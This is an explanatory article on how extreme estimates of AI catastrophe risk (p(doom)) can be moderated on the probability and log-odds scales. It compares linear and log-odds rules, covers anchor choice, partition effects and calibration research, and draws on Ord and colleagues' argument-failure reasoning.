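# Moderating extreme probabilities of catastrophe on the probability scale and on the log-odds scale

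## Probability, odds and log-odds, and why people are told to moderate extreme estimates

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often summarize their views as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Published figures run from about 0% to more than 99%. People near either end are likely to be told to moderate their estimates, which means making them less extreme to allow for their own fallibility, since humans tend to be overconfident. A change that is large in percentage points can be small in log-odds, and vice versa.

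The spread of figures became general news in September 2026. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), traced the attention to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and to support for him from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Much higher and much lower views circulated the same week. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chances of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2024 LeCun had given a figure below 0.01%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. Harford (2026), in *The problem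 with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing about a billion people as below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

These numbers do not all describe the same event. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, Marcus's claim stops at 2030, and the AI forecasters were asked about a billion deaths. Someone could hold 0.5% for 2030 and 30% for the century without contradiction, so part of the spread is not disagreement. For moderation, an estimate is extreme if it is close to 0% or 100%, whether or not it is unusual. A 30% chance of extinction within five years would startle most people, but Gowers (2026) observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that it is not an extreme position in some circles.

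People with very low estimates and people with very high ones both get this advice. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover, if very powerful AI arrived soon, under 10% or over 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

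### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 200 events. If about 180 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 happen, the forecaster is overconfident, because the stated probabilities were too close to certainty. Overconfidence can also occur at the bottom of the scale, as when a forecaster gives 1% to each of 200 events and ten of them happen instead of two. A forecaster can overstate danger without being overconfident in this sense. If disasters given a 30% probability happen only 10% of the time, the estimates were too high, but correcting them means moving them further from 50%.

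Psychologists have often measured overconfidence in the laboratory, using questions with known answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction. Nobody therefore has a calibration record for p(doom), and the case for moderating it has to rely on records from other questions. Harford describes a project, in which Tetlock takes part, that tries to narrow this gap by also forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can observe and score those outcomes.

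### Three ways of writing one probability

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 90% becomes 0.9/0.1, or 9:1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so 9:1 becomes 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

Ian Pollock, on the blog *Rationally Speaking*, uses two jurors to show why the choice of scale matters. Alice thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 90%, and Bob with probability 99%. In odds, that is 9:1 for Alice and 99:1 for Bob. Although the two seem to agree, Pollock concludes that they should still be arguing and that Alice should probably vote to acquit.

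Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Statisticians usually use the natural logarithm, as *Odds and Probability*, a page of course notes from the University of Illinois, does. With base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. Log-odds in decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so adding 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten.

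| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Log-odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1:9,999 | −13.29 | −40.0 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −9.96 | −30.0 |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | −20.0 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.17 | −9.5 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | +3.17 | +9.5 |
| 99% | 99:1 | +6.63 | +20.0 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | +9.96 | +30.0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | +13.29 | +40.0 |

The two halves of the table mirror each other. Yampolskiy's 99.99% lies exactly as far above even odds as 0.01% lies below them.

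The log-odds scale has no ends, since a probability of 0 corresponds to minus infinity and a probability of 1 to plus infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore proposed in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) that neither should count as a probability, much as infinity is not a real number. Mathematicians in the comments objected that probability theory needs both, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1 and a contradiction must have probability 0. The dispute matters little for dice, but it does matter for estimates like the p(doom) of 0% that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave in 2024. Taken literally, his estimate is one percentage point below 1% on the probability scale, but infinitely far below it on the log-odds scale.

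### Two moves measured in five ways

If one person moderates an estimate from 99% to 90%, and another moderates theirs from 0.01% to 1%, who has changed their estimate more?

| Measure | 99% to 90% | 0.01% to 1% | Larger move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 down | 0.99 up | 99% to 90% |
| Risk multiplied by | 0.91 | 100 | 0.01% to 1% |
| Chance of survival multiplied by | 10 | 0.99 | 99% to 90% |
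| Odds | divided by 11 | multiplied by 101 | 0.01% to 1% |
| Log-odds | 3.5 bits down | 6.7 bits up | 0.01% to 1% |

The pessimist has moved nine times as far as the optimist in percentage points, but the optimist has moved almost twice as far in bits. The second and third rows show why. Going from 99% to 90% changes the risk little in proportion, but it raises the chance of survival tenfold, from one in a hundred to one in ten. Going from 0.01% to 1% raises the risk a hundredfold and barely changes the chance of survival. The odds reflect both changes, because the factor for the odds is the factor for the risk divided by the factor for survival. For the optimist, that is 100/0.99, or about 101.

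A request for equal concessions can mean equal changes in percentage points or equal changes in log-odds, which multiply or divide the odds by the same factor. If a pessimist moves from 99% to 90%, the change is 9 points, or a factor of 11 in odds. An optimist at 0.01% who matches the points moves to 9.01%, while one who matches the factor moves to 0.11%, about 82 times lower. If the optimist moves first, from 0.01% to 1%, the change is 0.99 points, or a factor of 101 in odds. The pessimist then concedes far more under log-odds, moving from 99% to 49.5% rather than to 98.01%.

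The choice of scale also affects how researchers measure opinions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard, offering seven answer ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They converted each range to its midpoint and reported a mean rise of 6 percentage points among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk. This design suits an audience whose median answer was in the 40–60% range, but it would detect a listener's move from 99% to 90% and miss a move from 0.01% to 1%.

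### Evidence adds up in log-odds

The main argument for treating log-odds as the natural scale comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The ordinary form of the rule is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

The same formula holds for the hypothesis that H is false. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), and what remains is the odds form:

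new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* gives an example in which someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell rings with probability 20% if the die shows a 1 and 10% otherwise. The odds of a 1 start at 1:5. If the bell rings, the likelihood ratio is 2:1, so the new odds are 2:5, which is a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

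Evidence that multiplies the odds adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting point, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The same evidence can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. In an example from *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the probability starts at 50%, and five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2:1, raise it to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Each piece adds one bit to the log-odds, but the first raises the probability by 17 percentage points and the fifth by only 3.

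Yudkowsky's other example in the 2008 post is one of the two moves measured above. A proposition starts with a probability of 0.0001, or −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the proposition is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which brings it to −20 decibels, a probability of about 0.01. So a reasoner should go from 0.01% to 1% on finding evidence of roughly 100 to 1 for a proposition, and from 99% to 90% on finding evidence of 11 to 1 against it. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that distance in log-odds equals the amount of evidence needed to cover it.

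He credits this way of thinking to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* recommends taking the logarithm of the odds because the terms can then be added. Jaynes tried rewriting the passage in natural logarithms, which he found prettier, but went back to base 10 because readers couldn't understand the results. A reader quotes the story in a comment on *logodds or logits*, a 2011 post introducing a paper on the subject by Brian Lee and Jacob Sanders.

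Ordinary judgments of performance also sometimes match the log-odds scale. *log odds are better than probabilities*, a post by a former developer of machine-learning classifiers, compares two improvements of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Going from 50% to 60% is a modest improvement, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten of every eleven errors. On the log-odds scale, the improvements are 0.6 and 3.6 bits.

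### What the choice of scale leaves open

Probability, odds and log-odds are interchangeable notations. Yudkowsky writes in his post that probabilities and odds convert to each other without loss, so one may use whichever is convenient. A commenter there adds that the behaviour of log-odds at the extremes does not make probabilities flawed. Log-odds alone therefore cannot determine how far anyone should move an estimate. They measure how much evidence a move requires, but not whether the person at 0.01% has any reason to make it.

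Some readers doubt that equal steps in log-odds even describe equally important changes in probability. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule* contrasts a rise from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ with a rise from 1% to 10%. The steps are nearly the same size in log-odds, 3.3 bits and 3.5 bits, but only the second would change what any sensible person does.

The objection is strongest when money is at stake. A commenter on Pollock's post imagines lotteries with equal prizes. If one ticket has a 10% chance of winning and another has a 1% chance, the better ticket is worth ten times as much. At 99% and 90%, the better ticket is worth only 1.1 times as much. The odds differ by a factor of 11 in both pairs, so a buyer who compared odds would badly overpay in the second case. Pollock conceded the point for expected utility, the average value of an action weighted by probability, but kept his view for beliefs,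 because 99% is about 11 times harder to reach with evidence than 90%.

Probabilities multiply gains and losses, while evidence adds to log-odds. To turn a reminder that people are overconfident into a correction, one has to say what may have gone wrong in the original estimate, because the reminder is neither a loss nor an observation about AI with a known likelihood ratio. If the whole argument behind an estimate of 99% or 0.01% might be worthless, there is a case for mixing in some other probability. If the argument is sound but its author has given the evidence too much weight, there is a case for shrinking the log-odds. The two corrections can give very different results.

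## Two rules for moderating a probability

Both rules move the original estimate, p, toward a chosen anchor probability, a, by a fixed share of the gap between them. The gap is measured in percentage points under the linear rule and in log-odds under the log-odds rule.

### The linear rule

The linear rule is a weighted average of the estimate and the anchor:

new p = (1 − w)p + wa.

Here w is the weight of the anchor, between 0 and 1. Suppose w and the anchor are both 10%. An estimate of 99% contributes 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, the anchor contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the new probability is their sum, 90.1%. This reduces the distance from the anchor by a tenth, from 89 percentage points to 80.1.

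The formula limits how low or high a moderated probability can be. An estimate of 0% becomes wa, and an estimate of 100% becomes 1 − w(1 − a). In the example, the floor is 1% and the ceiling is 91%, so Andreessen's 0% would become 1%. Near the floor, the original estimate has little effect on the result. An estimate of 0.01% becomes 1.009%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the anchor and 0.009 from the estimate. An estimate of one in a million becomes 1.0001%. The first estimate is 100 times the second, but its moderated value is less than 1% larger.

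Forecasters use the rule to adjust an average of several forecasts. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the anchor is the long-run average of whatever people are forecasting, so it would be 20% for rain in a place where it rains on 20% of days. A multiplier below 1 pulls the forecasts toward that average, and one above 1 pushes them away.

### The log-odds rule

Write L(p) for the log-odds of p. The log-odds rule is

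L(new p) = L(a) + g × (L(p) − L(a)),

where the slope g is between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 leaves the estimate alone, and a slope of 0 replaces it with the anchor. The same rule without logarithms is

new odds = (odds of p)^g × (odds of a)^(1 − g).

An anchor of 50% has odds of 1:1 and log-odds of 0, so the rule only multiplies the estimate's log-odds by g. If g = 1/2 and the estimate is 99%, the estimate's log-odds are +6.63 bits, and half of that is +3.31 bits. Converting back gives odds of 9.95:1 and a probability of 9.95/10.95, or 90.9%.

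If the anchor is 10%, its log-odds are −3.17 bits, and the estimate of 99% is 9.80 bits higher. Half of that distance is 4.90 bits, so the new log-odds are −3.17 + 4.90 = +1.73 bits. That is a probability of 76.8%, much lower than with an anchor of 50%.

Statisticians usually write the rule with a slope and a shift. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) multiplies the log-odds by a slope γ and adds the logarithm of a number δ. Their γ is the g used here, and δ equals the odds of the anchor raised to the power 1 − g. A δ of 1 means an anchor of 50%. With a slope of 1/2, a δ of 1/3 means an anchor of 10%. Anyone who fits a slope and a shift to past forecasts also chooses an anchor, perhaps without noticing.

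Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the rule to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used the slope to test calibration. Cox read a slope between 0 and 1 as a sign that the stated probabilities "vary too much". A slope above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a correction of this kind, used because language models tend to hedge toward 50%.

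The log-odds rule has no floor or ceiling. The moderated probability can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the original estimate, and estimates of exactly 0% and 100% do not move. For a very small p, the odds are almost equal to p, so with an anchor of 50% the new probability is roughly p^g. If g is 1/2, this is the square root, which halves the number of zeros, so one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, and one in a trillion becomes about one in a million. A different anchor multiplies these results by a constant. For an anchor of 10% the constant is 1/3, so one in a million becomes about one in three thousand.

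### Both rules can make the same two moves

With an anchor of 50%, halving the log-odds turns 99% into 90.9%. It also turns 0.01% into 0.99%, because odds of 1:9,999 become almost exactly 1:100. On this view, the pessimist and the optimist make the same concession, since each gives up half of their distance from even odds on the log-odds scale.

A linear rule with an anchor of 50% cannot make both changes with the same weight. Going from 99% to 90% takes a weight of 18.4%, while going from 0.01% to 1% takes only 2%. The larger weight would move the optimist from 0.01% to 9.2%, and the smaller one would move the pessimist only from 99% to 98%.

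Someone who recommends both moves need not be thinking in log-odds. The linear rule from the first example, with a weight of 10% and an anchor of 10%, turns 99% into 90.1% and 0.01% into 1.0%. Because the anchor is low, the pessimist is 89 points away from it and the optimist only 10, so removing a tenth of each distance moves the pessimist down by about 9 points and the optimist up by about 1.

Both rules can reproduce the two moves because each rule has two adjustable numbers, and two moves are just enough to determine them. To get exactly 90% and 1%, a linear rule needs a weight of 10.1% and an anchor of 9.8%, and a log-odds rule needs a slope of 0.49 and an anchor of 47%. The two moves are therefore no evidence for either scale unless something else determines the anchor.

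### Where the rules give different answers

The rules come apart on other estimates. The table applies the log-odds rule and the three linear rules just described to eight starting points.

| Original estimate | Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | Linear, w = 18.4%, anchor 50% | Linear, w = 2%, anchor 50% | Linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.10% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
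| 0.01% | 0.99% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 17.4% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 39.6% | 33.7% | 30.4% | 28.0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 89.2% | 82.0% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |

The log-odds rule and the linear rule in the last column agree on the original pair of moves but differ elsewhere. At one in a million, the log-odds rule gives 0.1% and the linear rule gives 1%. At 99.99%, Yampolskiy's figure, the log-odds rule leaves a 1% chance of survival and the linear rule leaves 9%.

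The log-odds rule, however, sometimes changes an estimate more than the linear rule does. It raises 1% to 9.1%, while the linear rule raises it only to 1.9%, and it raises 10% to 25%, while the linear rule leaves 10% unchanged. Someone who likes the log-odds rule because it keeps very small estimates small also has to accept that it multiplies a 1% estimate by about nine.

At 30%, the two rules move the estimate in opposite directions. The log-odds rule raises it to 39.6% because its anchor is 50%, and the linear rule lowers it to 28% because its anchor is 10%. This difference in direction comes from the anchors rather than the scales, since halving the log-odds distance from an anchor of 10% would also lower the estimate, to 17.9%.

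Telling people to move "toward the middle" hides this choice, because the middle need not be 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) measures how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the frequency of the event. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme there than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. A forecaster in Phoenix who moved a 40% forecast toward 50% would make it more extreme. Human extinction has no such frequency to look up, so people who agree on the scale may still disagree about whether a 30% estimate is too high or too low.

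If the two rules share an anchor, they nearly agree close to it. There, the linear rule multiplies a small change in the estimate by 1 − w, and the log-odds rule multiplies it by g. With an anchor of 50%, w at 25% and g at 0.75, an estimate of 70% becomes 65.0% under the linear rule and 65.4% under the log-odds rule. The choice of scale therefore makes little difference for most everyday forecasts, and calibration data from the middle of the range can hardly distinguish between the rules. With the same settings, however, an estimate of 99.99% becomes 87.5% under the linear rule and 99.9% under the log-odds rule.

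### Changing the question changes the answer

Suppose someone believes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% in each year of the coming century. Without moderation, the risk for the century is 1 − 0.9999^100, or just under 1%. Halving the log-odds of the century figure, with an anchor of 50%, gives 9.1%. But if the same person moderates the yearly figure first, it rises to 0.99%, and the risk over 100 years becomes 1 − 0.9901^100, or 63%.

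The person's beliefs are the same in both calculations. The log-odds rule multiplies smaller probabilities by larger factors, 99 for a risk of 0.01% and about 9 for a risk of 1%. Dividing a period into shorter ones and moderating the risk for each therefore increases the total risk. If the person moderated the risk for each day and compounded it over 36,500 days, the risk for the century would exceed 99.9999%.

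The linear rule's result also depends on whether the yearly or the century figure is moderated. With a weight of 10% and an anchor of 10%, moderating the century figure gives 1.9%, while moderating the yearly figure and compounding it over the century gives 64%.

Most of the problem comes from using the same anchor for a year and for a century. A 50% risk every year would leave humanity almost no chance of surviving the century. A yearly risk of 0.69% gives a 50% risk over a century, and a yearly risk of 0.105% gives a 10% risk. Converting the anchor this way removes nearly all of the discrepancy.

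| Rule | Risk for the century if one moderates the century figure | Risk for the century if one moderates each year and compounds |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% for both | 9.1% | 63% |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% per century or 0.69% per year | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% for both | 1.9% | 64% |
| Linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% per century or 0.105% per year | 1.90% | 1.93% |

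Laplace's rule of succession, a well-known formula for estimating unfamiliar risks, has a similar defect. It estimates the chance that an event will happen on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. Suppose that a kind of disaster has not happened in the past 100 years. If the century counts as one trial, the rule gives a chance of 1/3 for the next century. If each year counts as a trial, and the estimate is lowered after each further year without a disaster, the chance of at least one in the next century is about 50%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification that does not depend on the unit of time. Moderation needs a similar modification, and converting the anchor comes close to providing one.

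A question can be reframed in ways that don't involve time. Suppose a person gives a claim a probability of 99% and then joins it to a fair coin toss, making the new claim "this is true and the coin lands heads". The joint claim has a probability of 49.5%, which does not look extreme, and halving its log-odds moves it only to 49.75%. Since the coin lands heads half the time, this implies a probability of 99.5% for the original claim, so moderation has made the person more confident in it. A rule based only on how extreme a number is will give different results for the same belief depending on how someone words the question, so the person has to decide which question to moderate before applying either rule.

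### Exclusive possibilities can add up to more than 1

Moderated probabilities can fail to add up to 100% even when there are only two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the anchor for catastrophe is 10%, the anchor for no catastrophe has to be 90%. Someone who used 10% for both and halved the log-odds distance to the anchor would turn 99% and 1% into 76.8% and 3.2%, which add up to 80%. Guthrie and Franck recommend adjusting the probability of the event and subtracting the result from 1 to get the other probability, rather than using the formula again. An anchor of 50% avoids the problem because it is the same for an event and its opposite.

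With three or more possibilities, moderating each probability toward 50% does not keep the total at 100%. Suppose someone thinks the first global catastrophe of the century has a 1% chance each of coming from AI, nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, with a 97% chance that none of these happens. The next table shows the four probabilities moderated first claim by claim toward 50%, and then in two ways that keep the total at 100%.

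| Outcome | Original | Each claim, linear, w = 18.4% | Each claim, log-odds, g = 0.5 | Mixed with equal shares, w = 18.4% | Square roots, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| None of these | 97% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| Total | 100% | 118.4% | 112.4% | 100% | 100% |

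Someone who took the linear figures seriously would pay $118.40 for four bets that together return exactly $100.

With an anchor of 50%, the linear rule gives n possibilities a total probability of 1 + w(n − 2)/2, so the total grows with every possibility added to the list. With ten possibilities and the same weight, it would be 174%. For the log-odds rule with the same anchor, the total depends on the probabilities themselves, but it exceeds 1 whenever at least three of them are above zero. If all are below 50%, the rule raises every one. If one is above 50%, the rule lowers it but raises the others by more in total, because it multiplies small probabilities by larger factors.

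Programmers face the same problem when a model has to choose among several labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common method that corrects each label's probability separately, as a yes-or-no question, so the results may not add up to 1. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of correction methods, and its programs that work label by label divide the results by their total so that they do.

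Dividing the log-odds figures in the table by 112.4% gives 8.1% for each catastrophe and 75.6% for none. These numbers are consistent, but the person's probability of no catastrophe has fallen from 97% to 75.6%. Applying the rule only to the question of whether any catastrophe will happen would have lowered it to 85%. Berta and colleagues found that methods designed for several labels at once are essential when there are many labels.

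### Moderating a whole distribution

A better repair is to moderate the whole list of probabilities together. The linear version mixes the list with a second list, which serves as the anchor:

new pᵢ = (1 − w)pᵢ + waᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the original probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its anchor. If the anchors add up to 1, so do the results. The log-odds version raises each probability to the power g and divides by the total:

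new pᵢ = pᵢ^g / (sum of all pⱼ^g).

With two outcomes, the power formula is the log-odds rule with an anchor of 50%. Machine-learning researchers call it temperature scaling when they apply it to a model's outputs, and use it to correct overconfident classifiers and to control how random a language model's text is. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) applies the power formula to model outputs. It also describes label smoothing, a training method that applies the linear formula to the labels from which a model learns, so that the correct label shares some of its weight equally with all the others.

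Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the power formula gives the one closest to the original. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The power formula also preserves the ranking of outcomes by probability. As g approaches 0, all outcomes that started above zero approach the same probability, while those that started at zero stay there. Mixing with equal shares also preserves the ranking, but it gives every outcome a probability of at least w divided by the number of outcomes.

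A more flexible version can correct some outcomes more than others. In *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026) take one outcome as a baseline and adjust the log-odds of every other outcome against it, each with its own slope and shift. In one of their examples, a neural network gave a blurry picture of a plane a 94% probability of being a plane and a 4% probability of being a cat. The correction changed these to 80% and 12%, and the probabilities of all ten labels still added to 1. The choice of baseline affects the corrected probabilities, but Vennos and colleagues found the effect was small.

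These methods guarantee a total of 1, but equal shares depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the table, mixing with equal shares raises the combined risk of the three catastrophes from 3% to 16.2%. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" listed, the same weight would raise it to 11.6%. The power formula is even more sensitive to this choice. In the earlier example with a yearly risk of 0.01%, someone could list 101 outcomes, one for a catastrophe in each year of the century and one for no catastrophe. Taking square roots and rescaling then gives a risk of 50% for the century, compared with 9.1% for a list of two outcomes.

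People's own judgments have a similar weakness. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's estimates lean toward equal shares of whatever events an analyst lists. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, found the effect in most of the scenarios it tested, though weaker than in the original. For example, people may start from 1/2 when asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, but from 1/7 when asked which day will be the hottest. An estimate formed this way already leans toward equal shares, and moderating it toward them makes it lean further.

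The remedy is to choose the anchor for the broad question first and then divide it among the detailed outcomes. If the anchor for a catastrophe of any kind is 50%, each of the three catastrophes gets a third of that, and the linear rule raises their combined risk to 11.6% however finely the person divides them. This works in general because the linear rule averages a group's original probability and its anchor using the same weights as for a single outcome.

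For the log-odds rule, the formula with unequal anchors is

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ^g × aᵢ^(1 − g),

where the sign ∝ means that one divides by the total at the end. The result is independent of how finely one divides a group only if the anchor divides it in the same proportions as the original estimate. If the anchor spreads its 50% risk over the hundred years just as the original estimate spreads its 1%, the risk for the century is again 9.1%. If the anchor puts most of its risk in the early years and the estimate puts most of its risk in the late ones, the answer is lower. The linear rule needs no such condition, which is a real advantage for anyone who has to moderate many related estimates.

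### What consistency adds in practice

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several corrections on groups of related questions. They had the language model GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 questions about events such as elections and economic data, along with related questions that another model wrote. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility should add up to 1, but before correction the squared gap between their total and 1 averaged 0.22, equivalent to a total that is off by 0.47.

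One correction, a linear rule, pulled each forecast toward the average of its group, with a weight based on how much the model's answers varied when it forecast the same question ten times. This reduced the squared gap by only 1%. Applying the same rule to log-odds reduced it by 16% but increased the corresponding gap for an event and its negation by 67%. Both versions pull the event and its negation toward the same anchor, which is correct only if the anchor is 50%.

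The linear version also improved the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, by 0.9%, while the log-odds version made it 2.3% worse. These results are weak evidence about the two scales, because the weights came from the variation between repeated answers, not from a record of overconfidence. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the log-odds rule by multiplying the log-odds by the square root of 3 (about 1.73), the Brier score got 1.7% worse and the inconsistency of exclusive outcomes, including events and their negations, rose by 28%.

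Another correction changed the forecasts by the smallest squared amount that made them all consistent. This removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The gain is modest because making forecasts consistent can also make a correct one less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are contradictory, because anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. The smallest change sets both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

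The best method was a language model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 86% of the inconsistency among exclusive outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues gave the model only the questions and probabilities, without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as from making the smallest change that renders the forecasts consistent.

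## The chance that the argument is wrong, which leads to the linear rule

The case for the linear rule rests on the possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine someone reading a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that the reader should not simply adopt this number, because the scientists had to assume that their argument was sound in order to calculate it. Among a billion arguments that seem sound, many would have hidden flaws.

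Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Since the argument is either sound or not, the law of total probability gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

This is the linear rule in different notation. The original estimate p is P(X given A), and the weight w is P(not-A), the chance that the argument is flawed. The anchor a now has a definite meaning. It is P(X given not-A), the probability the reader would give to the catastrophe after learning that the argument had failed. For this kind of error, the weighted average follows from the rules of probability, so the choice of scale is not a matter of taste.

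In Ord and colleagues' example, the report looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that risk at one in a thousand too. The result is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The second term supplies 99.9% of the total. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The second term is also the floor of the linear rule, so it remains even if the scientists conclude that the catastrophe is impossible.

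### How often arguments fail

Nobody has a record of how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues borrowed error rates from other work. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 articles in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many mistakes go unnoticed or don't lead to a retraction.

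Ord and colleagues take some of their evidence on arithmetic errors from hospitals, where mistakes can kill. The median error rate in studies of drug charts was about 5%, and between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so roughly 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts probably calculate more reliably than busy hospital staff, but Ord and colleagues doubt they are many orders of magnitude better. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

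These rates can't all be used as w with the same anchor. A rounding error usually changes the conclusion very little, so the risk given that kind of flaw is close to the original estimate. Anyone who sets w at 11% to account for such errors should use an anchor close to that estimate. If the anchor is the risk given that the argument fails, w should include only the chance of flaws serious enough to make it fail.

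To estimate w for a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, such as one asteroid with a measured position and speed, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. The chance that the argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C),

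where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, and C means that the calculation is correct. With a 99% chance for the theory, 95% for the model and 99% for the calculation, the argument has a 93.1% chance of being sound, so w is 6.9%.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the conduction of heat, but the theory of his time did not include radioactive decay, which also heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Checking the arithmetic again would not have helped in either case, though it would have in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected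 metric ones.

### The safety of particle colliders

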